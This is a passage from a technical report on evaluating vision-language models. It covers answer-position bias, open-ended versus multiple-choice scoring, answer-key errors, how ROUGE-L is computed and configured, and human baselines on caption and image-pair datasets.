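Some models choose certain answer letters too often. In the character-tracking study, InternVL2 answered E to 42% of the questions, although E was correct for only 24%, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered A about two thirds of the time. This bias can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often those letters are correct. A model that always answered E would have scored 24% on this set, slightly more than the 20% expected from random guessing.

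The simplest check is to shuffle the options and run the test again. Piercy and colleagues did this with Gemini and, in a separate test, replaced the option letters with digits. Neither change moved accuracy on any benchmark by more than 1.3 points. This is reassuring for Gemini, though half of their uncertainty intervals were too wide to rule out a shift of two points. A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions, because a model may lose ten correct answers and gain ten others.

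Rotating the options is a stricter check. A question with four options runs four times, with every option moving one place each time, so the right answer appears once at each letter. The model gets a point only if it is right all four times. A model that always answers B is right in exactly one rotation, so it scores 25% when the four runs are averaged but 0 under the strict rule. The expected score from random guessing falls from 25% to 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. But the check takes four times as many runs, and a model that knows the answer but makes one mistake also gets nothing, so strict scores aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy.

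Shuffling or rotating the answer options doesn't fix weak distractors. If only one option mentions a clay mould, a model that searches for that detail will find the option in any position.

A multiple-choice test can become useless if its answer options keep a fixed layout. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes five-option volume questions with this flaw, and Gemma4-31B answered 100% of them correctly without the images. The paper treats this as a shortcut based on the answer's position. Testing without images was enough to reveal the problem, and shuffling the options would be the obvious fix.

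Rosenthal and colleagues found that typography still affects accuracy after the answer options are rotated. They averaged results over all rotations of every question, so a preference for one position could not explain the differences between formats. On average, accuracy was about 6 points higher with capital letters as labels than with lower-case ones. Writing "(a)" instead of "a)" lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and putting each option on its own line instead of using commas raised it by about 1 point.

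In the study's most dramatic result, LLaVA-OV's accuracy on A-OKVQA fell by nearly 50 points, to 42.4%, when the options had labels like "(a)" and stood on separate lines. Only 47.5% of its responses were valid labels, and the researchers counted everything else as wrong, even the right letter with a stray bracket. Of the valid responses, 89% were correct, which is about what the model scored in its good formats. Most of the drop therefore came from the model failing to return a bare letter, which better answer extraction might have fixed.

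Invalid responses don't explain other drops in accuracy. With Roman numerals and dots, again on separate lines, 99.4% of LLaVA-OV's responses were valid but only 59.9% were correct, compared with 91.1% correct for capital letters in the same layout.

Part of the cause is how models split text into chunks, called tokens. Some models merge "(A" into one token, so the letter A never appears on its own in the prompt, and four of the seven models did worse when this happened. Gemma-3 never merges them, and its accuracy varied the least. Newer models vary too. GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% on V\*Bench, a test of small details in large images. A two-point lead on that test means little unless both models were given the same format, and it may mean little even if they were.

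### Taking the options away

The most direct way to find out how much the options help is to remove them. Piercy and colleagues gave models the same videos and questions, but let them write their own answers. An LLM judge compared each answer with the text of the right option and rated it from 0 to 100, and a rating of 80 ("mostly correct") or more counted as correct. The researchers did this with two judges. In a separate step, a language model that couldn't see the video read the answer and picked the option closest to it, or none. The table shows the results for Gemini, in percent:

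| Benchmark | With options | Open-ended (two judges) | Matched back to an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 / 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 / 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 / 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 / 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 65.6 / 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2 | 43.6 / 38.0 | 49.3 |

On EgoSchema, Gemini's accuracy falls by 50 or 58 points, depending on the judge, when it answers without seeing the options. Most of this drop comes from the scoring, so it doesn't show that Gemini understood few of the videos and owed the rest of its score to the options. When the matcher used the same answers to pick an option, it picked the right one 73.9% of the time, only 6.7 points less often than Gemini did when it chose for itself.

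EgoSchema's options are long sentences that summarize an activity. A correct open-ended answer may summarize the same activity with different details and get a middling rating. The average rating from both judges was about 58, so many answers must have fallen between wrong and mostly correct. The cutoff of 80 counts all of these as failures. Across all six benchmarks and all four ways of answering, multiple choice beats open-ended answers by 13.0 points at a cutoff of 50, 29.1 points at 80 and 42.2 points at 90, so the size of the gap depends on how complete an answer must be to count as correct.

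Matching, by contrast, can give a model too much credit. If a model writes "something has gone from the second picture", a matcher would choose (B), that the editor removed the people, because no other option fits, even though the model never mentioned people. The 73.9% is the share of answers good enough to separate the right option from four particular distractors, and weak distractors make that easy.

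The other benchmarks look different. On LVBench, matching gives a score of only 67.7%, not much higher than the stricter scoring and 16.4 points below the score with options. The options seem to have helped there, whether by prompting the right idea, allowing elimination or permitting a lucky guess. The matcher found no suitable option for 12.6% of the LVBench answers, and these counted as wrong. A model that had to choose a letter would get some of them right by luck.

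### Forced guessing

Lucky guessing explains much of the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores in the character-tracking study. Al-Ratrout and colleagues also asked their questions without options, and an LLM judge gave each written answer 0, half or full marks. InternVL2 scored 38.0% on 129 multiple-choice questions but 13.0% on 47 open-ended ones, with no written answer earning full marks. The researchers report gaps of 12 to 25 points for their four models and take them as evidence that multiple choice overstates what the models can do.

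Correcting the multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses among the five options gives a different picture:

| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 23.3 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| InternVL2 | 38.0 | 22.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.2 | 21.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 |

After correcting for guessing, the gap nearly disappears for three of the four models. InternVL2 still has a gap of 9.5 points, but that could easily be noise, because there were only 47 open-ended answers and humans checked the judge on only 20. The paper is right that the raw scores overstate the models' ability, but guessing may be nearly the whole reason. On EgoSchema, the same correction lowers Gemini's score by only about 5 points, so guessing explains little of the gap there.

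Giving models an option to decline doesn't reliably stop them from guessing. One of the five options in these questions was already "I don't know", and InternVL2 chose it 2.3% of the time. When the researchers added a sixth option, "I cannot determine this from the video", InternVL2 chose it in 3.1% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL in 11.6% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video never. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to yes-or-no questions and removed the image, which made "unknown" the right answer. Six of their seven models never chose it. Two of those six chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the image, so they were able to use the option.

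Tests of abstention need their own blind baseline. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined questions that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting the right option. On one such set, a simple classifier using only the text perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable questions. A model could do well on that set by noticing how the questions were built, without checking the image.

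Scoring programs sometimes guess when a response matches no option. In *SAW-Bench* (2026), the extraction prompt instructs a language model to pick a letter at random in that case. If the evaluated model declines to answer, it is therefore still marked correct at the rate of chance, and its accuracy score doesn't show that it declined.

Removing the options can also change which model comes first. Rosenthal and colleagues compared model rankings from multiple-choice and open-ended answers and found a Kendall's tau of 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. Formatting may account for part of the disagreement on A-OKVQA, whose standard labels are bracketed lower-case letters that several models failed to return properly. The open-ended rankings depend on an LLM judge that the researchers did not systematically check against human judgments.

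### Showing the options at the last step

Open-ended answers are hard to score, and options can give hints. For agents, Piercy and colleagues propose a compromise called option-delayed replay:

1. The agent works on the question without options, and a program saves every step, including what the agent found in the video.
2. The program restores the saved run at a chosen point and adds the options to the prompt.
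3. If that point is the last step, the agent can only choose a letter. If it is halfway through, the agent can go on searching with the options in view.

The result is an option letter, so exact match can score it without a judge. The options can't have influenced any search that happened before they appeared.

The researchers tried this on six benchmarks with the Gaia loop and two published agents, Deep Video Discovery, which searches captions of the video, and Active Video Perception, which gathers visual evidence without captions. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, showing the options only at the last step gave scores no more than 3.4 points below those with options from the start. On EgoSchema, the Gaia loop scored 81.0% with options from the start and 80.8% with options at the end, although the two judges had accepted only 18.2% and 24.2% of its written answers. Across the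 six benchmarks, showing the options at the end recovered 79–100% of the gap between the Gaia loop's open-ended and multiple-choice scores.

The 79% falls to 33% when the cutoff for open-ended answers is 50. The comparison with ordinary multiple choice is more reliable because it doesn't involve a judge. It suggests that these agents use the options mainly to make the final choice, and rarely need them to find the evidence.

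Showing the agents the answer options halfway through their search made them more likely to search for clips next (10.1% of the time, up from 4.0%) and less likely to inspect individual frames. The effect on accuracy was small and mixed. Deep Video Discovery gained on NExT-QA and Video-MME v2 but lost on QBench-Video.

Withholding the options until the last step only keeps them from guiding the agent's search. Once the agent has the options and all its notes, it can still eliminate distractors or rely on language habits. A question with only one plausible option stays easy no matter how late the options appear, so replay doesn't replace the blind baseline.

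### When the key is wrong

All these tests depend on the answer key being correct. To check the key for LVBench, Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators go through all 1,549 questions. Each annotator wrote an answer and noted where the evidence appeared in the video before seeing the published key. The annotators found 19 questions unanswerable and corrected the keyed answer on 313 of the remaining 1,530, or 20.5%.

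For 94 questions, about 6%, the annotators chose a different one of the original options. For the other 219, they rewrote the text of the answer, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the letters were wrong. One glaring fault was a question that listed "RACE TO RESCUE" as both option A and option D, with only D counted as correct.

Under the corrected keys, the accuracy of Gemini's direct answers rose from 84.1% to 84.9% and the Gaia loop's from 82.2% to 86.3%, moving the agent from second place to first. A lead of two points can therefore depend on errors in the key, though the researchers don't take the result as proof that the agent is better. The blind baseline rose only slightly, from 40.7% to 41.8%.

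Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so the questions that every model misses are a good place to start. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions in their collection that none of 12 models ever answered correctly. Human reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of these were defective.

### How far better design helps

Most of these faults may belong to particular benchmarks, and careful designers may be able to avoid them. For *MMRA*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about how two images relate to each other. Their annotators tended to describe the right option in more detail than the wrong ones, which let a text-only model pick it out. After they rewrote the questions and options in four kinds of task, the text-only model scored close to chance on three of them. It stayed well above chance on the fourth, which is about objects with similar uses, because common sense is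 often enough to answer those questions.

MMMU-Pro is a larger fix of the same kind. *Promptception* describes how its designers removed the MMMU questions that models could answer from text, raised the number of options from four to ten, and added a version in which the question appears inside the image. Ten options reduce the expected score from guessing to 10%. But more options and one round of filtering are not enough to make accuracy depend mainly on the images. Asadi and colleagues tested six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, and on every one, each model's accuracy without the images was larger than the accuracy the images added. Filtering removes only the questions that the text-only models of the time could answer, and later models probably know more and guess better.

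*MMGist* applies stricter filters to questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues dropped 40.7% of the questions because models could answer them from the text alone, then dropped those that nearly every model got right and those with faulty answer keys. This left 7,262 of the 23,250 questions, and only 15.7% of those from MMMU. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3% on the filtered set, but their order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 with the full set.

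This is the best evidence in favor of the format. Even a flawed multiple-choice benchmark may be good enough to sort models that differ widely. But the 27 models range from about 25% to 67% on the filtered questions, and a high correlation over such a range is weak evidence that the benchmark can rank two models a few points apart. The correlation also doesn't make the scores themselves meaningful, so a user who needs to know how often a model will be right can't rely on them.

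Disclosing the options late is less useful for models that answer in one pass, since they have no separate search that the options could influence. Rosenthal and colleagues tried a similar method in which each model wrote an open-ended answer and then received that answer together with the options. Most models scored higher than with open-ended answers alone, but the choice of labels and punctuation still affected their scores.

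Comparing two systems on the same questions removes some of the inflation because both get the easy questions right, but this works only if they are equally good at answering without the video. On EgoSchema, the Gaia loop scored 81.0% and Gemini's direct answers scored 80.6%. Without the video, they scored 44.4% and 47.6%. The video therefore added 36.6 points for the Gaia loop and 33.0 for direct answering, a difference that the ordinary scores don't show. With 500 questions, the uncertainty on each gain is about 5 points either way, so this difference could be due to chance. A larger set of questions might settle it, and the extra runs without video would take little compute because their prompts are short.

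## Computing ROUGE-L step by step

Exact match hardly works for full sentences, which need a metric with partial credit, such as ROUGE-L.

Lin (2004) introduced ROUGE-L in *ROUGE* as one of four ways to score automatic summaries. Even a simple manual evaluation at a large summarization contest would have taken over 3,000 hours. ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and the L refers to the longest common subsequence. Researchers later adopted the metric for captions. Kaya and colleagues, for example, used accuracy for most of their benchmarks but ROUGE-L for image captions.

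### Why a subsequence

Many overlap metrics count matching n-grams, which are groups of *n* consecutive words, for a chosen *n*. Counting single words ignores their order. "The gunman killed police" would get a perfect score against "police killed the gunman" because they contain the same words, even though they describe opposite events. Longer n-grams take order into account, but one changed word stops every n-gram that contains it from matching.

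Lin's example compares two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", with the reference "police killed the gunman". The only two-word sequence each candidate shares with the reference is "the gunman", so a metric that counts shared two-word sequences scores both candidates equally, although they have opposite meanings.

A subsequence is a list of words that appear in a text in the same order, with any number of other words between them. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest one that two texts share. Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman". For the candidate "police kill the gunman", the LCS is "police the gunman", which is three of the four words, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.75. For "the gunman kill police", the LCS is "the gunman", and the score is 0.50. ROUGE-L doesn't require choosing an n-gram length *n*, and changing one word shortens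 the LCS by at most one word.

Using the LCS helps with short sentences. BLEU works poorly on single sentences because long word groups rarely match, as Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) note in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, which describes a large caption dataset and its scoring server. For example, "Remove all the people" and "remove the people from the picture" share one two-word group and nothing longer, but their LCS has three words.

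One weakness of the LCS is that it counts only one chain of words. In "the gunman police killed", the chain can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both, so this candidate also scores 0.50. The LCS also ignores gaps between matching words. Against the reference A B C D E F G, the candidates A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D both score 0.57, although only the first keeps its four matching words together. Lin proposed a variant, ROUGE-W, that rewards unbroken runs by raising their length to a power. With a power of 2, the first candidate still scores 0.57 and the second falls to 0.29.

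### Finding the longest common subsequence

A program finds the length of the LCS by filling in a table. Let the reference have the words $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the candidate the words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and write $L(i,j)$ for the length of the LCS of the first *i* reference words and the first *j* candidate words. Then

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i = 0 \text{ or } j = 0 \\ L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } x_i = y_j \\ \max\big(L(i-1,\,j),\ L(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

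The program compares the latest word from each text. If the two words match, it adds them to the longest common subsequence of the words before them. If they don't, it ignores one of the two, choosing the option that leaves the longer common subsequence.

Here is the table for "the gunman kill police", with the candidate down the side and the reference across the top:

| | (none) | police | killed | the | gunman |
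|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| gunman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| kill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| police | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The program fills the cell where "the" meets "the" by adding 1 to the 0 diagonally above it to the left. "Gunman" extends the chain to 2. "Kill" matches nothing, so each cell in its row copies the larger of the values above it and to its left. "Police" matches a reference word, but that word comes before "the gunman" in the reference, so the match only starts a new chain of length 1. The answer is the 2 in the bottom right corner.

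Two ten-word captions need a table of 100 cells, so a computer can score a whole test set in seconds.

### From the LCS to a score

ROUGE-L uses the precision and recall introduced earlier, with the LCS as the number of shared words. For a candidate of *n* words and a reference of *m* words,

$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

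The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Substituting the two fractions into the formula gives a simpler version:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{LCS}}{n + \beta^2 m}, \qquad\text{and with } \beta = 1, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{m + n}$$

As β grows, the score approaches recall. The summarization contests that Lin worked with set β so high that only recall counted. This was reasonable for summaries with a target length, such as 100 words. Captions often have no such limit, so a model could raise its recall by writing longer ones.

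ROUGE-L cannot exceed the ordinary F1 for shared words, because it counts only matches in the same order. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, the documentation for a scoring tool in the TorchMetrics library, compares "My name is John" with "Is your name John". The sentences share three of their four words, so F1 is 0.75. But "name" and "is" appear in opposite orders, so the LCS has two words and ROUGE-L is 0.50.

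The next table scores three candidates against "remove the people from the picture", which has six words.

| Candidate | Correct? | Words | LCS | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove the text from the picture | no | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| erase everyone in the background | acceptable | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| the people standing in the original picture have been removed from the picture | yes, but wordy | 13 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

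The first candidate matches every word except "people", so its score is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6), or 0.83. It gets the edit wrong but still scores much higher than the others, because ROUGE-L gives "people", the word that matters most, the same weight as "the". The second candidate is an acceptable description but shares only "the" with the reference, so its score is 2 × 1 / (5 + 6), or 0.18. The third candidate's LCS is "the people from the picture". Its recall equals the first candidate's, but its extra words lower its precision, so its score is 2 × 5 / (13 + 6), or 0.53.

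### Settings that change the score

Different programs can give different ROUGE-L scores for the same sentences. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) measured how much the settings matter. Grusky repeatedly scored a summarizer that copies the first three sentences of a news article, using the original ROUGE program and changing one setting at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Effect on ROUGE-L (points out of 100) |
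|---|---|
| Strip word endings (stemming) | +1.31 |
| Remove very common words | −0.99 |
| Use β = 1.2 instead of 1 | +1.21 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +9.92 |
| Split sentences at every period | −3.44 |
| Don't split the text into sentences | −11.17 |

The top five models on this dataset differed by an average of 0.53 points, so most of these settings can change a score by more than that.

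**The value of β.** The COCO server uses β = 1.2, which Chen and colleagues describe as the usual way to favor recall. According to a comment in the released code (*rouge.py*, Vedantam 2015), the value was updated after a discussion with "Hovey", probably Eduard Hovy, who had worked with Lin on an earlier version of ROUGE. Grusky examined the code's history and concluded that the number was a mistake. In the original program, 1.2 is a value for the power in ROUGE-W, and a different parameter controls the balance between precision and recall. Both accounts could be true, since the value could be a mistake even if it was discussed.

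With one reference, β = 1.2 raises the score only if the candidate is longer than the reference, so the error doesn't always inflate scores, contrary to what Grusky writes. It raises the score of the wordy caption above from 0.53 to 0.56, but lowers that of "remove all the people" from 0.60 to 0.58. Nearly all caption papers use this value, so it doesn't prevent comparisons between them, but it does prevent comparisons with F1 scores from other programs. The same value is also the default in aac-metrics, a library for scoring audio captions (*Source code for aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l*).

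In the Ignite library, the "F" score is identical to recall by default, because PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.nlp.rouge* sets alpha, the parameter that balances precision and recall, to 0. The documentation's example gives a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.5 and an F of 0.5, whereas the F1 would be 0.55.

**Stemming** strips word endings, so that "removed" and "remove" become the same word. Without stemming, "removed the people from the picture" scores 0.83 against our reference, the same as the false sentence about text. With stemming, it scores 1. The wordy caption's score doesn't change, because its "removed" comes after "the people" instead of before. The COCO server doesn't stem, and TorchMetrics doesn't by default. Stemming is optional in Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, another widely used package. Grusky suspects that about half of all published ROUGE scores used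 stemming.

**Splitting text into words.** The COCO server first runs a standard tokenizer, a program that splits text into words and punctuation marks, and then removes the punctuation. Vedantam's file contains only the next stage, which splits at spaces. Running that file alone on "Remove the people from the picture." gives a score of 0.67 against the same sentence in lower case with no period, because neither "Remove" nor "picture." matches. Hyphens cause smaller differences. TorchMetrics replaces punctuation with spaces by default, which turns "black-and-white" into three words, while splitting at spaces leaves it as one. Grusky found no standard program for languages other than English.

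**Truncation and repeated words.** An evaluation script for LLaVA models hosted on Hugging Face scores descriptions of differences and edits, including those for the Spot-the-Diff and MagicBrush datasets. It cuts each candidate off after 512 characters, which can raise the precision of a rambling answer by discarding its end. The script then uses the "rouge" package, which, unlike Lin, counts repeated words only once. In the example on the package's PyPI page, *Rouge*, the candidate has 44 words, 36 of them distinct, and the ROUGE-L precision is 19/36. Under this rule, our six-word reference has a length of five because it contains "the" twice, and "remove all the people" scores 0.67 instead of 0.60.

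Some code doesn't compute the LCS. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge* uses a standard Python routine that finds blocks of consecutive matching words and adds up their lengths. The total can be smaller than the length of the LCS.

Lin defined one version of ROUGE-L for single sentences and another for whole summaries. The summary version computes the LCS between each reference sentence and every candidate sentence, then counts the reference words that appear in at least one of these LCSs. Suppose the reference is "The people are gone. The sky is brighter." and the candidate has the same two sentences in the opposite order. If a program treats each text as one long string, the LCS can include only one of the sentences, and the score is 0.50. The summary version matches both sentences, so the score is 1.

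A list of changes has no natural order, so the summary version is fairer to captions that describe several changes. Google's package offers both versions, as rougeL and rougeLsum. By default, rougeLsum splits sentences only at line breaks, so a caption written on one line counts as one sentence unless the user turns on automatic splitting. For single-sentence captions, both versions give the same score.

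### Several references

Caption datasets often have several references for each image. Lin scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the best score. His program also leaves out each reference in turn and averages the results, so that system scores can be compared with human scores. The VQA score does this with its annotators for the same reason.

The COCO server follows another rule. It takes the best precision from any reference and the best recall from any reference, and only then combines them:

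$$P = \max_j \frac{\text{LCS}_j}{n}, \qquad R = \max_j \frac{\text{LCS}_j}{m_j}$$

where $\text{LCS}_j$ is the candidate's LCS with reference *j*, and $m_j$ is the length of that reference. The two maxima can come from different references. Take the candidate "a dog on grass" and these references:

| Reference | LCS | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
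| a brown dog lies on the green grass | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The candidate has a recall of 1 against the short reference and a precision of 1 against the long one, so its COCO score is 1.0, even though it scores no more than 0.67 against any single reference. Vedantam's released code follows the published formula. It takes the highest precision and the highest recall across the references, then computes F from those two values.

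Other packages combine the references in other ways. The same candidate and references would score as follows:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| COCO: best precision and best recall, taken separately | 1.00 |
| TorchMetrics default: best F1 from one reference | 0.67 |
| Ignite default: add up the matches and lengths for all references, then report recall | 0.60 |
| Ignite's "best" option: reference with the highest recall, then report recall | 1.00 |

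The COCO rule never gives a lower score than the best single reference with the same β. How much higher the score is depends on how much the references differ in length. COCO's annotators were told to write at least eight words, so a reference as short as "a dog" should be rare. The problem is probably larger for edit instructions, where "crop it" would be a natural reference alongside a much longer one.

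The number of references also affects the score, because each extra reference is another chance to match. On the COCO server, captions written by people average 0.484 with five references per image and 0.626 with forty. Scores based on one reference therefore can't be compared with scores based on five, even if the same program computed both.

### What the Rogue Scores audit found

ROUGE-L has so many settings that a score means little without a description of how it was computed. To see how often papers provide one, Grusky searched about 100,000 machine learning papers and found 2,834 that reported ROUGE scores. He then checked whether each paper named a package and its settings, named a package that has no settings to choose, or released code with the complete ROUGE evaluation.

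Only 20% of the papers gave enough information to repeat the scoring. 5% listed their settings, and 35% cited a package. Grusky compares the 20% with the 39% of psychology studies that other researchers managed to reproduce, but the psychology figure comes from repeating the experiments, not from checking whether the papers gave enough information to do so.

He also tested 17 packages against Lin's original program on about 13,000 summaries. All but one had errors, and the exception comes bundled with a faulty version of the same name. The next table shows how often three popular packages' ROUGE-L scores without stemming differed from the original program's.

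| Package | Summaries with a different ROUGE-L score |
|---|---|
| COCO caption code | 100% |
| "rouge" | 100% |
| Google, rougeL | 97% |
| Google, rougeLsum | 0% |

These percentages count every difference, however small, so they don't show how far apart the scores are. Some of the errors come from differences in definition. Google's rougeL fails because it treats a summary of several sentences as one string, as its documentation explains. This problem disappears on one-sentence captions. The COCO code uses β = 1.2, which changes almost every score, but usually not by much.

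In the worst case, though, the differences are very large. Grusky chose a faulty package and favorable options, which he says other peer-reviewed papers had also used, and rescored the simple summarizer that copies three sentences. Its ROUGE-L rose from 36.58 to 73.89, compared with 44.57 for the best real model in his comparison.

About 76% of the package citations were for software with errors. Grusky estimates from this that more than 2,000 papers used such software. He assumes that papers without a citation chose their packages in the same way as the others, which is plausible but impossible to check. His tests also used only news summaries with one reference each, so they don't cover the COCO rule for several references. For captions, that rule may well matter more than any setting he measured.

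The audit also found that Google's package sets no fixed random seed when it estimates the average score by repeatedly resampling the test set, so the average may change slightly from run to run. The ROUGE tool in Hugging Face's evaluate library, which is built on Google's package, turns this resampling on by default.

Grusky tested Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), which is the latest version on its download page, and "rouge" 1.0.1, which is also the version available for download. According to its download page, "rouge" may give slightly different results from the original program.

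### What to report

A few short tests can show how an unfamiliar package computes ROUGE-L. With "remove the people from the picture" as the only reference, "remove all the people" should score 0.60. A score of 0.58 means β is 1.2, 0.50 means the package reports recall, and 0.67 suggests that it counts repeated words once. "Removed the people from the picture" scores 1 with stemming and 0.83 without. The dog example shows how the package combines multiple references.

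Anyone who publishes a ROUGE-L score should state:

- the package and its version, or the exact code;
- whether the score is precision, recall or F, and the value of β;
- whether the program stems words or removes common ones;
- how it handles capitals and punctuation, splits text into words, and cuts long answers;
- whether it uses the sentence or the summary version, and how it finds the ends of sentences;
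- how many references each item has, and how the program combines them;
- how it averages the scores, and whether the scale runs to 1 or to 100.

A paper can report these settings in one line, for example: "ROUGE-L F1 (β = 1), rouge-score 0.1.2, rougeL, no stemming, default tokenizer, no truncation, best F1 over three references, plain mean over all pairs, scale 0–100."

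## Using ROUGE-L for captions and for relations between images

A ROUGE-L score is hard to interpret without knowing what a good answer would score. Two people describing the same picture rarely write the same sentence, and how much their sentences overlap varies by dataset, so a score of 0.40 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another.

### What people score on captions

The best-known human ROUGE-L scores for captions are 0.484 with five references per image and 0.626 with forty, both from the COCO evaluation server. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for every test image and scored it as if a model had written it. Only 5,000 randomly chosen test images had forty references.

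Chen and colleagues also studied how consistently people choose words, and their simple model shows why extra references raise the score. Suppose anyone who describes a sunny street has a 10% chance of using the word "bright". The chance that at least one of five references contains it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With forty references, the chance is over 98%. ROUGE-L counts only shared words that come in the same order within one reference, but the same reasoning applies to whole sentences. A set of forty references is more likely to include a sentence much like the candidate.

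Tan and colleagues also calculated human agreement on COCO, with three captions per image, and got 34 on a scale of 0 to 100. Ordinary human captions can therefore score about 0.34, 0.48 or 0.63, and the scores probably differ mainly because the number of references does.

A score of 1.0 is not a realistic target on any of these tests, because a model would have to predict somebody's wording for nearly every image, which people can't do either. But a model can still score higher than people do, because it can learn the most typical wording, just as it can learn the most popular short answer.

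### Three datasets of image pairs

Sentences comparing two images are harder to score than captions because the writer also chooses which difference to mention and which image to describe it from. Three datasets appear repeatedly in this work.

**Spot-the-Diff** has 13,192 pairs of frames from surveillance cameras, averaging 1.86 captions per pair. *MILEBENCH* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that probably comes from it, since the pictures show a parking lot. The reference is "There are 2 people on the left image."

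**CLEVR-Change** uses computer-generated scenes of simple colored shapes. A caption in its style would be "the small red cube has moved".

**Image Editing Request**, the dataset by Tan and colleagues that supplied the photographs with people removed, has 3,939 image pairs. Its sentences are instructions, such as "remove the people from the picture", and average 7.5 words. The vocabulary is only 786 words, excluding the rarest words.

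### High overlap, poor captions

Tan and colleagues trained their model separately on Image Editing Request, Spot-the-Diff and NLVR2, a set of photograph pairs with statements that are true of both pictures together. They had people compare the basic and full models on 100 image pairs from each dataset.

| Dataset | Human agreement (ROUGE-L) | Full model (ROUGE-L) | Pairs where neither caption was good |
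|---|---|---|---|
| Image Editing Request | 45 | 37.25 | 60 of 100 |
| Spot-the-Diff | 31 | 31.38 | 35 of 100 |
| NLVR2 | not given | 22.94 | 22 of 100 |

On Spot-the-Diff, the model's captions overlapped with the references as much as people's captions overlapped with one another. But the raters liked neither caption in more than a third of the cases, so matching human agreement on overlap doesn't show that the task is solved.

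The comparison may slightly favor the model. Tan and colleagues don't explain exactly how they calculated human agreement. If they compared each person's caption with the others, the human captions had one reference fewer than the model's. That could explain a small part of the result, but not 35 bad pairs.

The dataset with the highest ROUGE-L score has the most bad captions, and the one with the lowest score has the fewest. This doesn't prove that higher scores go with worse captions, because an image-editing expert rated the edit requests and may have been stricter than the other raters. But you can't tell which task a model does better from a score of 37 on one dataset and 23 on another. Edit requests, for example, are short commands with a small vocabulary, so two of them overlap a lot even when they describe different edits.

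ROUGE-L matched the raters' preferences better when models were compared within one dataset. The full model scored higher than the basic one on all three datasets, and the raters preferred it each time. But on Spot-the-Diff, the full model also scored higher on ROUGE-L than an intermediate version (31.38 compared with 28.26), while the intermediate version scored higher on BLEU-4 and on METEOR, an overlap metric that accepts synonyms. The raters didn't compare those two versions, so it isn't known whether ROUGE-L or the other two metrics ranked them correctly.

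For edit requests, Tan and colleagues chose METEOR rather than ROUGE-L as their main metric, after checking by hand that it agreed with human judgment on their validation set. They rejected CIDEr, a caption metric that gives rare words more weight, because a model could get a high score by reusing a few short phrases.

### ROUGE-L next to accuracy

These datasets later became part of larger benchmarks. *Fine-tuning Multimodal LLMs to Follow Zero-shot Demonstrative Instructions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEMON, whose core version has 29 tasks with several images per question. DEMON scores multiple-choice answers by accuracy and open-ended answers by ROUGE-L. Its "visual relation inference" category combines the three datasets above with one that compares photographs of birds.

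MileBench, the 2024 benchmark by Song and colleagues, has 6,440 questions and follows a similar plan. Its relation category takes 200 questions from each of the three datasets and is scored by ROUGE-L. MileBench also uses ROUGE-L for ALFRED, a dataset in which the model states the next step of a household chore, and uses accuracy for everything else. Benchmarks can use different metrics for the same data. DEMON scores MMCoQA, a set of conversational questions, by ROUGE-L, while MileBench scores it by accuracy.

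Song and colleagues tested 22 models. Cheetor, a small open model that Li and colleagues had built alongside DEMON, scored highest on relation inference, well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model overall. Both models are now long out of date, but the comparison is still a useful warning.

| Task | Metric | Chance | Cheetor (7B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding actions | accuracy | 25.0 | 24.2 | 61.8 |
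| Questions that need knowledge | accuracy | 25.1 | 28.5 | 85.3 |
| Text in images | accuracy | 24.6 | 24.8 | 83.3 |
| Relation inference | ROUGE-L | printed as 0 | 21.9 | 15.3 |

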